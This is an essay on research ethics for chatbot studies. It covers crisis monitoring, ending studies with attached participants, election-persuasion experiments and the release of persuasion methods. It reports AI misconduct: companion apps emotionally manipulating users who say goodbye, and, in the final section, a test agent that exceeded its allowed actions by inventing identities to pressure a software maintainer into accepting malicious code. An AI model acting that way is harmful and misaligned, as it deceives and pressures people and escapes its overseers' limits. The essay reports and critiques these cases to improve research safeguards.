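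Graupensperger and colleagues ran a two-week pilot in which a classifier checked conversations in real time for signs that a participant might harm herself or someone else, or be harmed by someone. They made the classifier highly sensitive, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer crises. Ten of the 125 participants (8%) triggered an alert, and a clinician reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours.

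None of the alerts led to a phone call. Five concerned self-harm, but those participants had written about things like the fear of dying during a panic attack or feeling like a burden, not about suicide. The others involved things like ordinary conflicts with other people. Ten false alarms are acceptable for a prototype that nobody had tested on people with complex needs. But the pilot excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts and may not have included any crises, so it can't show how many the classifier would have missed.

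In their two-week companion study, Deng and colleagues gave participants the contact details of the team's clinical psychologist and reported no adverse events or crisis interventions.

The researchers' own data make that claim less reassuring. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 70 of the 17,305 exchanges for self-harm, though some of these may have been fiction, since participants were talking to invented characters. The researchers describe this screening as part of their analysis, not as real-time monitoring. More than half of the flagged exchanges came from the group with the lowest scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety, so a team that watched only its high-risk participants would have missed them. Several mildly distressed participants also neared or passed the threshold for moderate depression in the week without chats, and passing it would be an adverse event under a broad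 definition.

### The large trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran with an ethics board's approval. They had 981 people use ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", which means compulsive use with harmful consequences.

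People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, so loneliness may have caused the use. Heavy use can still be a warning sign even if it isn't the cause, and software can record it without anyone reading a chat. Dependence after the first week also strongly predicted dependence at the end. A safety team could therefore survey participants at the end of the first week to decide whom to check on during the next three.

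Judging the cause of a change is harder. On average, participants socialised slightly less at the end of the trial than at the start, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain the change. A reviewer deciding why one participant stopped seeing her friends has the same problem and even less information.

Fang and colleagues also had language models classify the chatbot's replies. On average, about 4% of replies in a neutral voice and 3% in a more engaging voice overlooked a user's distress and failed to suggest contacting another person. The classifiers may have made many errors, but researchers could run them during a trial as well as afterwards. Someone could then check on a participant whose chatbot kept ignoring her distress.

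*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes a British trial of relationship-seeking AI, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, that gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants also received educational resources each week and a longer explanation at the end. One body at Oxford and another at the UK AI Security Institute approved the research.

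People pressed the button only for technical problems. But when the researchers analysed the ratings, they found what they called signals of dependency in 23% of participants, who grew sadder about the end of each week's conversations while liking the AI less. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a deliberately distant one. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more person for every 11.

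About 800 people had a relationship-seeking version, so the estimate implies roughly 35 extra cases, none of which were reported with the button. The pattern isn't an illness and the estimate is imprecise, but the result shows the weakness of relying on participants to report this kind of harm. A button works for an insult or a frightening reply, but someone becoming attached to a chatbot may not think anything is wrong. The weekly ratings did contain this information, and a team that reads such ratings as they arrive can call people whose scores rise sharply.

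### Adverse events specific to influence

Every list of adverse events should include death and hospital admission, but a list taken from drug trials would miss most of the harm that a manipulative or overly affectionate chatbot is likely to cause. Researchers could add events that capture this harm, with thresholds they have first tested in a pilot.

| Event | What would trigger a review | First response |
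|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Her score rises by a full point on the five-point scale that Fang and colleagues used, or her daily use doubles after the first week | A researcher calls and offers shorter chats or an early exit |
| Withdrawal from friends | She cancels plans in order to chat, or reports less contact with people two weeks in a row | A researcher calls and asks what else has changed in her life |
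| Delusional belief | She writes that the chatbot has chosen her for a mission or is sending her hidden messages | The team pauses the chatbot and a clinician calls the same day |
| Harmful decision | She stops taking a medicine or moves her savings on the chatbot's advice | The team corrects the advice at once and helps her reverse the decision if possible |

Some of these events will also happen to people who never use the chatbot, because friends move away and people quarrel. The researchers should ask the comparison group the same questions about them.

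Researchers should record a belief as a delusion, and therefore an adverse event, only if it disrupts a participant's life and doesn't respond to evidence. In Kirk's trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Philosophers disagree about machine consciousness, so becoming slightly more open to the idea isn't a delusion, and researchers should report the shift as an effect of the study.

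A safety board should also compare group averages, because some harms are too small to detect by reviewing participants individually. In Kirk's trial, participants who discussed their emotions with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

### What "no adverse events" means

Even perfect monitoring can't rule out a rare harm in a small trial. If each participant has the same chance p of suffering it, the chance that all n participants escape is

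(1 − p)ⁿ

If each participant independently has a probability p of a harmful event, the chance of seeing no events among n participants is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A trial of 100 people with no events is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The table applies this to the trials above. It shows what researchers could have concluded from each trial if they had found no case of a given harm, and how likely each trial was to miss a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

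| Trial | People using the chatbot | Highest plausible rate after no cases | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 102 | 2.9% | 90% |
| Therabot | 106 | 2.8% | 90% |
| Graupensperger and colleagues | 125 | 2.4% | 88% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 0.3% | 37% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 0.15% | 14% |

A trial with 500 people, which is large for this field, would have a 61% chance of missing a harm that affects one user in 1,000. Yet at that rate, 28,000 people would suffer the harm on a service with 28 million monthly users.

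The figures in the table are optimistic. Only about 800 people in Kirk's trial used a relationship-seeking version. For a harm that only those versions cause, the highest plausible rate is therefore about 0.4%, and the chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm is 45%. The calculation also assumes researchers notice every case. If they notice only half, the highest plausible rate doubles.

Researchers would have to expose about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for mild dependence, but no board should approve a larger trial to find a suicide attempt. It would be better to combine results from trials that are being run anyway, but this works only if they all define and count events the same way. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined these events, so researchers can learn less from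 combining them.

### Reading private chats

Having staff read every chat is the surest way to notice a crisis, but also the most intrusive. People tell chatbots a great deal. In Kirk's trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their scores for the other signs of attachment. Participants who know a clinician will read every word may leave out the thoughts the clinician needs to see. They will also behave less like ordinary users, which makes the results less realistic.

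Leaving the chats unread during a trial is also hard to defend. The researchers gave the participant the chatbot and are recording what she writes. If she describes a plan to kill herself and nobody reads it until the analysis three months later, the researchers will have had a warning and failed to act on it.

For most trials, the best compromise is for software to check every chat and for a clinician to read only the flagged passages, with enough of the conversation to understand them. Olisaeloka and colleagues also favour this kind of approach, because manual review of every conversation is unlikely to work on a large scale. The workload looks manageable: if 2,000 people triggered alerts at the same rate as participants in Graupensperger and colleagues' pilot, clinicians would have about 11 alerts to review each day.

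Researchers need to test the software before they rely on it. They can send it invented messages from people in crisis, including indirect ones. When other researchers sent simulated messages of this kind to HopeBot, a chatbot that screens people for depression, it answered suicidal statements with generic reassurance. During the trial, a clinician could also read a random sample of chats that the software didn't flag. If 300 of them contain no missed crisis, the share of unflagged chats that do is probably below 1%, by the same 3/n rule. The clinician would be reading the private conversations of people who have shown no sign of trouble, so the consent form has to mention these checks.

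Privacy measures can also make it harder to help a participant in danger. Deng and colleagues linked chats to survey answers only through random identification numbers, which protects people if the data leak. But in an emergency, someone has to match the number to a name and phone number. One person outside the research team could hold the list of matches and open it only after an alert.

The consent form should say that software will check the chats, who may read them and how quickly, and what would lead to a phone call. It should give the hours when a clinician is on duty. A participant who thinks someone is always watching may wait for the researchers to step in when she should be calling a crisis line.

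## Ending a study when participants have become attached

A trial of a companion chatbot usually ends when the researchers switch the chatbot off. A participant who has become attached to it then suffers a loss that she wouldn't have faced without the study. An ordinary debriefing does little for her because it is designed to correct false beliefs, and she may miss the chatbot while knowing that it was software.

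### How quickly a study can create a bond

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 people who already used Replika or Character.ai talked once a week to a plain chatbot given a four-sentence instruction. In the second week they rated it well below their own companions on most measures, but the gap began to close in the third week. By the fourth week, the difference in attachment was no longer statistically significant.

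The researchers also asked participants whether they would become restless or troubled if they couldn't use the chatbot. In all four weeks, participants rated the study's chatbot about two thirds of a point lower than their own companions on a seven-point scale. Either the new bond was weaker, or people didn't expect to miss a chatbot they had just started using. People new to companion chatbots might also bond more slowly, since these participants brought expectations from their own companions, and nearly a quarter of them had dropped out by the last week.

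Participants may also spend far more time with a chatbot than the researchers planned. The study in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* required 40 minutes of chat over about a month, but participants averaged 3.4 hours. In their last conversation with Day, the study's chatbot, one participant asked whether it ever went offline. Day replied that it was there whenever they wanted to chat again. Researchers can easily prevent such a promise by putting the study's end date in the chatbot's instructions.

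### What people lost when companion services changed

The best evidence on how such endings feel comes from commercial services. Users of Soulmate, a companion app, learned a few days in advance that it was closing. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected written accounts from 58 of them. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), they often described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Syracuse University reports that a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. People who answer such a survey are probably more attached than the average user.

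Users can also feel they have lost a companion while the service is still running. In 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay, and companions that had gone along with it began telling users to change the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the change as a natural experiment. The share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). That share is still small, and the forum may have attracted the most upset users.

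It is hard to tell from angry posts whether people are grieving or annoyed about losing a feature. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users imagined losing various things. They didn't expect to be much more disappointed about losing their companion than about losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. These were predictions, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

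Some endings seem to hurt less than others. *Disrupted Companionship* reports that people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly, and that the warning helped strongly attached users most. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, finds that users who ended the relationship themselves had more closure. Users who thought a change might be reversible got stuck trying repeatedly to fix their companion. Replika's maker may have encouraged such hopes when it restored some erotic roleplay for paying users after the outcry. People who choose to leave may be less attached to begin with, so the finding about closure doesn't prove that choice helps. Still, researchers can easily announce the end early, say clearly that it is final, and give participants some control over the last conversation.

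Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature on 15 July 2026, the day new Chinese rules on companion services took effect, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before permanent deletion (both reported by Sixth Tone). Researchers who switch off a chatbot on the last day of data collection are doing what Qwen did, though they usually have no legal deadline to justify it.

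### Consent given before the bond exists

Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, argue that consent at enrolment can't cover a later separation. A week without the chatbot wouldn't be hard for a participant on the first day, because she has no relationship with it yet, but several weeks later it may be the hardest part of the study. They want researchers to ask for consent again before any separation phase.

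Khan and Blagrove's case rests partly on biology. In close relationships between people or animals, one partner's presence can help regulate the other's stress, and they expect some people's bodies to adjust to an artificial partner in the same way. Taking it away would then leave a person worse off than before they met it, and another copy of the same model wouldn't replace it. This is still largely a prediction, since by their own count no published study has shown both that a person prefers one particular robot or chatbot to a matched alternative and that it regulates that person's body. The argument about consent doesn't depend on this prediction, because it requires only that people can't foresee how attached they will become.

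Renewed consent works only if a participant can refuse without losing the chatbot. If she must choose between losing it for a week and losing it permanently by leaving the study, she may accept the interruption because it is shorter. She should be able to skip the interruption and continue as before. Similarly, a participant who wants to stop sharing her data may stay in the study because quitting would end the relationship, so researchers should let her stop providing data and keep the chatbot until the planned end.

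A participant can't veto the end of the study, since that would oblige the researchers to run the chatbot forever. But they owe her early notice and a say in how it ends.

### Separation in steps

Researchers sometimes separate people from a chatbot because distress at separation is one sign of a bond. Khan and Blagrove describe several ways to do this, which differ greatly in what they require of the participant.

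1. **Brief silence.** The chatbot stays on the screen but stops responding for less than a minute, then resumes. The method comes from research on infants, in which a parent briefly keeps a still face. It is easy to reverse, but a silent chatbot also looks broken, so researchers may mistake irritation for distress.
2. **An outage that happens anyway.** Researchers send short surveys before and after scheduled maintenance or a service failure. They learn about separation without causing one, but they can't control its timing or length.
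3. **A planned absence.** Researchers remove the chatbot for a set period, then bring it back. If someone sleeps badly while it is away and better once it returns, it may have been helping her sleep. Deng and colleagues' week without companions was an absence of this kind, though it came at the end of their study. This level needs renewed consent.
4. **Permanent withdrawal.** The chatbot doesn't come back, so no later improvement can show what it was providing. Every companion study reaches this level at its end, including studies whose researchers had no interest in separation.

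Khan and Blagrove point out that making these studies more rigorous also makes them more harmful, because a study long enough for participants to form a bond is also one in which breaking it hurts most. Researchers can avoid some of that harm by measuring distress when the study ends, which has to happen anyway, instead of adding an interruption to measure it.

These steps are meant to measure a participant's bond with a chatbot and would be a poor way to wind it down. If the chatbot stopped replying without explanation, then was unavailable for a weekend, the participant might spend the last days of the study trying to repair the bond.

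Khan and Blagrove oppose deliberately separating people from a companion if they are young children, care-home residents or older adults who need assistance. They would study only interruptions that occur anyway, or people who are less vulnerable. But the end of a care-home trial can also separate residents from a companion. Researchers who can neither leave the companion in place nor arrange a gentle handover to staff and visitors have a strong reason not to introduce it.

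### When the chatbot discourages leaving

A participant's right to stop at any time protects her less if the chatbot tries to talk her out of stopping. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

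They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral or a manipulative farewell. The table shows how much longer people stayed.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
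| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond: complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint of something more to say kept people chatting mainly out of curiosity, and the other tactics often made them angry. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after the manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to go, and about 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring Jessie. A participant who wants to leave may therefore stay because leaving feels rude.

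In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. Those chats were too short to show what happens after a month, when guilt might matter much more. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and said how they would react. They recognised the curiosity message as more manipulative than a neutral one but were no more inclined to quit the app. Researchers therefore can't count on complaints to reveal the most effective tactic.

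An ethics board approved the experiments, which had some good safeguards. After Jessie's reply, a prominent "End Conversation" button appeared outside the chat, and nobody could continue for more than ten minutes. People earned 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't know this beforehand, so the money gave them no reason to stay. However, people who clicked the button had to confirm their choice in a second window. One click should have been enough, especially in a study of pressure to stay, because an accidental click would have done little harm.

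The paper's main text doesn't describe a debriefing or a check for distress, and at least one participant needed more protection. In a Reddit discussion of the study, this person wrote that Jessie reminded them of one former partner who had threatened suicide and another who had been violent. A consent form that mentioned "clingy or controlling messages" would have let people with such memories decline, probably without revealing which reply they would get.

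In a longer trial, the study page should show a stop button from the first minute. Pressing it should close the chat before the chatbot can reply. A separate link should let the participant leave the study.

### Comparing the duties at the end

Researchers have several ways to make an ending safer, and each has its own weakness.

| Duty | Benefit to the participant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
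| Renewed consent | She decides once she knows how attached she is | Fear of losing the chatbot may sway her |
| Tapering | She has time to fill the gap | Contact lasts longer, and each cut may frustrate her |
| Stop button outside the chat | She can leave without an argument | It does nothing for someone who doesn't want to leave |
| Copy of the conversations | She keeps a record of something that mattered to her | Rereading may keep her from moving on |
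| Continued access | She avoids a sudden loss | Her dependence may deepen |
| Referral | She gets help from a person | That person may not take the loss seriously |
| Later follow-up | Researchers find people who got worse afterwards | Some people won't reply or will play down their grief |

The stop button and the follow-up should be standard, because they require few resources and are very unlikely to hurt anyone. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows that a late follow-up is feasible. Four weeks after the 21-day trial ended, 65 of the 78 people in the chatbot group and 65 of the 77 in the control group answered another survey.

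Khan and Blagrove warn that people may hide their grief for a machine because they expect others to judge them. Researchers should therefore mention in the follow-up survey that some people miss a chatbot after a study, and ask about sleep and contact with friends as well as sadness. They shouldn't ask about the bond too often during the trial, because putting a feeling into words every week may strengthen it.

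A copy of the conversations also lets a participant rebuild her companion on a commercial service, as many Soulmate users tried to do. Khan and Blagrove note that EU data protection law gives people a right to take their interaction history with them. But the new service may use the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found, so researchers should mention this risk when they hand over the file.

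### Whether participants should keep the chatbot

The case for continued access is that the researchers helped create the need for it. Khan and Blagrove think people who already depend on a machine should be able to keep it, and that competent adults may choose to rely on one. Medical researchers often let patients keep a treatment that helped them in a trial, and someone who is less lonely with a machine companion has a similar claim. Continued access can also last for years. Khan and Blagrove cite a study in which 18 of 19 families still had their robot four years after a six-month trial.

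Letting participants keep a chatbot demands much more of researchers than letting them keep a robot, because a chatbot needs a server, a paid model and someone to watch for crises. Few teams can promise these for years. If the funding runs out after twelve months, the participant still loses the chatbot, now after a longer relationship. Continued access may also replace time with other people. Zhang and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in a survey of Character.ai users.

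Researchers could offer a milder version of the chatbot after the trial, but an attached participant may feel the change in its personality as a loss too, as Replika's users did. The researchers would have to tell her about the change beforehand and let her choose to stop using the chatbot instead.

On balance, it is better to extend participants' access to the chatbot briefly, with a fixed end date, than to end it suddenly or leave it open-ended. But if the researchers built the chatbot to manipulate people or foster dependence, they should explain to participants what it was doing, switch it off and offer human support straight away, even if some participants ask to keep it.

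### An exit plan for a four-week trial

Suppose 120 lonely adults use a friendly companion chatbot for four weeks while a comparison group doesn't use it. The chatbot isn't designed to manipulate anyone.

- **Before the start.** The consent form gives the date of the final shutdown and says that some people miss the chatbot afterwards. The chatbot's instructions include the end date and forbid it to promise to stay, claim that it will suffer, or argue with a goodbye.
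- **Day 21.** A researcher calls each participant for about 15 minutes, which takes 30 hours of staff time in all. The researcher asks how she feels about the ending and offers her a choice between finishing on day 28 and tapering until day 42. Her pay is the same either way.
- **Day 28.** She completes the main survey before any tapering begins, so the taper can't affect the trial's results. Research use of her chats ends here, but software continues to check them for signs of a crisis.
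- **Days 29 to 42.** If she chose to taper, she can chat for up to 20 minutes a day in the first week and three times in the second. She picks the day of her last conversation. When she says goodbye, the software shows a short farewell that the researchers wrote, confirms that the ending is permanent, and offers her a copy of her chats.
- **One week and four weeks after her last chat.** She answers a short survey about her mood, sleep, social life and use of other companion apps. The comparison group answers the same questions, except those about missing the chatbot. If her depression score has risen by five points on the PHQ-9, or she asks for help, a clinician calls her and can refer her for treatment.

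If participants reply at the same rate as in the 21-day trial, about 20 of the 120 won't answer the last survey. The researchers should phone those who don't answer, since they may include the people most upset by the ending.

A clinician can extend the taper once, by up to four weeks, for someone who is struggling. Participants who have no preference on day 21 could agree to let the software randomly assign them one of the two endings. Comparing those groups would show whether tapering helps, which none of the studies described here has tested.

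## Effects on people outside the study

Consent forms and debriefings reach only the people who take part, but a participant who changes her vote because of a study helps choose a government for everyone else. A study can also affect outsiders if someone reuses its methods on them, or if an AI agent contacts them during a test.

### Chatbots that canvassed voters before real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans took part in chats of about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

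Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a shift of almost four points on a 100-point scale in the United States and up to ten points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. When the researchers asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles had switched. David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that intentions aren't votes. The effects were also weaker a month later.

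Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) adds that the researchers fully debriefed everyone and chose at random which side the chatbot would argue for.

The random choice is the only one of these safeguards designed to protect other voters. A debriefing can correct false claims, but it would be odd for researchers to talk a participant back into her original vote, because that would be a second attempt to influence the election.

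### How many votes an experiment could move

The number of switched votes is at most the number of participants multiplied by the share who switch. For the American experiment, that is 2,300 × 0.04 = 92 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to another, so the margin could change by up to 184 votes. The table applies the same calculation to larger effects and to a study the size of the British policy trials, which had 76,977 participants.

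| Participants | Share who switch | Votes switched | Largest change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 4% | 92 | 184 |
| 2,300 | 10% | 230 | 460 |
| 76,977 | 4% | about 3,100 | about 6,200 |
| 76,977 | 10% | about 7,700 | about 15,400 |

Donald Trump won Wisconsin by roughly 29,000 votes in 2024. Even if every American participant had lived there and every switch had gone the same way, the experiment would have changed that margin by less than 1%. But George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by only 537 votes in 2000. A change of 184 votes would have been about a third of that margin. The largest study in the table could have shifted many times the number of votes needed to reverse the result.

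Randomising the direction makes the likely effect much smaller. If both chatbots are equally persuasive, most of the 92 switches cancel out, and the margin typically changes by about 2 × √92, or 19 votes. But one chatbot may be more persuasive than the other. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to stay truthful. If one side's chatbot were twice as effective, about 61 people would switch one way and 31 the other, changing the margin by 60 votes.

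These numbers are small, but researchers have to decide whether to run a study before anyone knows how close the election will be. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to finish anywhere from 100,000 votes behind to 100,000 votes ahead. A shift of 184 votes would then change the winner about once in 1,100 elections, and a shift of 19 about once in 10,000. The second risk is low enough that I would accept it for a useful study. However, millions of people share it, and every other team that runs an experiment before the same election adds to it.

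The bound also leaves out the people participants talk to. A participant who hears a striking false statistic from the chatbot may repeat it to her sister before the researchers correct it, and the sister gets no debriefing. Mock social media posts avoid this problem in studies of sharing, but researchers can't stop participants from discussing an election at home.

### The Montana mailers

Political scientists faced a similar dispute in 2014. That October, Kyle Dropp of Dartmouth College and Jonathan Rodden and Adam Bonica of Stanford University mailed flyers to 102,780 Montana voters, about 15% of those registered. They wanted to know whether information about candidates' politics would lead more people to vote in two state supreme court races.

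The contests were officially nonpartisan, but the flyer placed the four candidates on a line from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney for comparison. It called itself a "Voter Information Guide" and carried the state's official seal, which the researchers had no permission to use. The state office that enforces campaign law received more than 100 calls and emails protesting the flyer, according to the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices' *From the Commissioner…*.

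Before election day, the presidents of both universities sent voters a letter that apologized for the flyer and asked them to ignore it. The letter cost $51,343 to print and mail. In May 2015, the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices found in *McCulloch v. Stanford and Dartmouth* that the flyer amounted to campaigning for candidates, so the universities should have registered and reported their spending. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the universities paid nearly $13,600 to settle the complaint.

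The researchers chose these contests because neither had been close in the primary, and concluded that the study wouldn't change the outcome. They also sent 64,265 flyers to voters they classed as liberal or centrist and 38,515 to voters they classed as conservative or centrist, because they expected lower turnout among the liberals and hoped the extra votes would roughly balance.

Jeremy Johnson, a political scientist whom the commissioner asked to review the study, called the turnout assumptions guesswork. He also pointed out that the researchers seemed unaware of how much one contest had changed since the primary. Outside groups eventually spent more than $1.3 million on that contest.

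The flyer's effect on the vote depended on turnout, which the researchers had to guess. If the flyer had brought in an extra 5% of each group, it would have added about 3,200 votes on the liberal side and 1,900 on the conservative side. The difference of 1,300 is about 0.3% of the ballots cast in Montana that year. If only one group had responded, the imbalance would have been larger. Lin and colleagues didn't need to predict turnout, because they assigned the direction at random.

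Lin and colleagues' participants also knew they were in a study and could refuse, whereas the people in Montana received what looked like an official document. The two studies are similar only in their effect on people outside the studies, and neither team asked those people for consent.

Ethics review would probably not have caught the problem. The researchers never submitted the Montana study to Stanford's board, and Dartmouth's had seen only an earlier plan for New Hampshire. In Good Authority's *Campaign experiment found to be in violation of Montana law* (2015), Johnson argues that Dartmouth's board would likely have approved the Montana flyers anyway. Boards look at the risk to each participant, which is minimal for a mailed flyer, and nobody on the board is responsible for considering the candidates or the other voters.

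Johnson also objects that activists try to change an election because they care who wins, while researchers risk changing it only to learn how votes change. I find this less convincing, since a researcher's motive doesn't make the voters she sways any worse off. A better objection is that campaigners have to follow rules that let opponents and the public see who is spending money. Researchers who intervene in an election should follow at least the same rules.

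Researchers can often avoid affecting the election at all. Montana lets people vote by mail for 30 days before election day, so a team could recruit people who have already returned their ballots. These voters may defend their choice more stubbornly, which would make the chatbot look less persuasive than it is. Researchers could also limit the number of participants in each district. If a district's closest recent race was decided by 2,000 votes and a tenth of participants might switch their votes, 100 participants could change the margin by at most 20 votes, or 1% of the earlier margin.

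### Publishing what works

Researchers who find a way to make a chatbot more persuasive usually publish the method, and anyone can then use it on people who never joined a study. For example, in the British policy trials reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

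The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. The small model then matched or beat a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average from the same method.

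The method therefore helps most with the models that are hardest to control. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could use it to get around developers' safeguards. They still made their code and replication materials public and printed the full instructions in a supplement. They don't mention in the paper whether the release includes the reward model or the tuned chatbots, or explain why they released some things and not others. They say they did the research to help policymakers and technologists see where the danger lies.

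In the published findings, tailoring a chatbot's arguments to personal data added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people worry about this practice. Telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A regulator with a small budget could reasonably conclude that checking accuracy matters more than policing personalisation.

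Withholding the instructions would achieve little, because anyone can think of telling a chatbot to use facts. The reward model is harder to reproduce because the conversations used to train it are expensive to collect. Collecting 56,283 of them would cost roughly $225,000 at about $4 each, the price of a session in Shen and colleagues' study. But keeping the reward model private is pointless if the conversations and opinion ratings are public, because someone else can use them to train a new one.

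A sensible compromise is to publish the results and instructions, but share the reward model and rated conversations only with researchers who apply for them. Restricting access slows independent checks, and it would not stop a large company, which could collect similar data from its own users. It would mainly hold back small groups, which are the ones Hackenburg and colleagues worry about.

American ethics boards are told not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so they usually won't decide what the researchers should release. Funders could ask for a release plan before the study begins, when the researchers don't yet have a striking result they are eager to share.

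### A bystander in an agent test

A test of an AI system can affect outsiders even if it has no human participants. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents, which work through tasks on their own, could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure the most the models could do.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

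AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm. It cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

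The test did no damage, so it probably caused no outcome harm, but it still caused a process harm. Someone had to deal with a deceptive campaign that existed only because of a government test. That person was given no consent form, could not leave the study, and learned the truth only afterwards. Members of the Reddit community in the Zurich experiment were in much the same position, although the Zurich researchers had planned their deception and AISI hadn't.

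AISI's persuasion experiments went through ethics review because people took part in them. A cyber test needs the same review once its agent can send messages to strangers, even though it looks like a test of software. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because the instruction hadn't seemed necessary.

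AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access and to monitor tests as they run. Before a test, a reviewer should also ask whom the agent could contact. If the researchers need to see how the agent treats a maintainer, they can set up their own project and hire maintainers who know that some contributors may be AI agents. Those maintainers can consent, and the agent can't reach anyone else.

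### Whether public benefit is enough

Researchers usually defend these risks by arguing that the knowledge protects the public. Campaigns and criminals can already use persuasive chatbots, and voters are safer if someone independent has measured their effect. AISI makes a similar case for its tests, which are meant to find dangerous behaviour before more capable models are widely available.

One objection is that the public never agreed to the experiment. Jon Tester, a senator from Montana, wrote that universities can't use his state's elections as a "political laboratory experiment" (The Dartmouth, *Political study spurs controversy in Montana*, 2014). His complaint would still apply if the study's flyers had changed no votes, because Montanans are entitled to decide who may experiment on their elections.

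Taken literally, the objection would rule out any study that might affect an election by even one vote, because nobody can get the consent of every voter and a single refusal would stop the study. Voters also never consent to the advertisements that campaigns test on them. But researchers can present the plan to people who answer to the public, such as election officials, or to a few dozen randomly chosen voters. Those consulted may accept a small study in which the direction of influence is random but reject anything that carries a state seal.

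The defence also holds only if the study is necessary to gain the knowledge it is meant to produce. Lin and colleagues have a fairly good case for this, since people may respond differently to a chatbot when a real vote is near. The Montana researchers have a much weaker case, because they could have studied turnout by sending a plainly labelled flyer to far fewer people.

AISI learned something important, but it didn't set out to test whether agents would deceive strangers, so it can't use that discovery to justify the exposure afterwards. A public vote wouldn't have settled whether the exposure was acceptable either. Everyone who uses software shares the benefit of the test, but one maintainer had to face the agent, and other people can't consent for that person.
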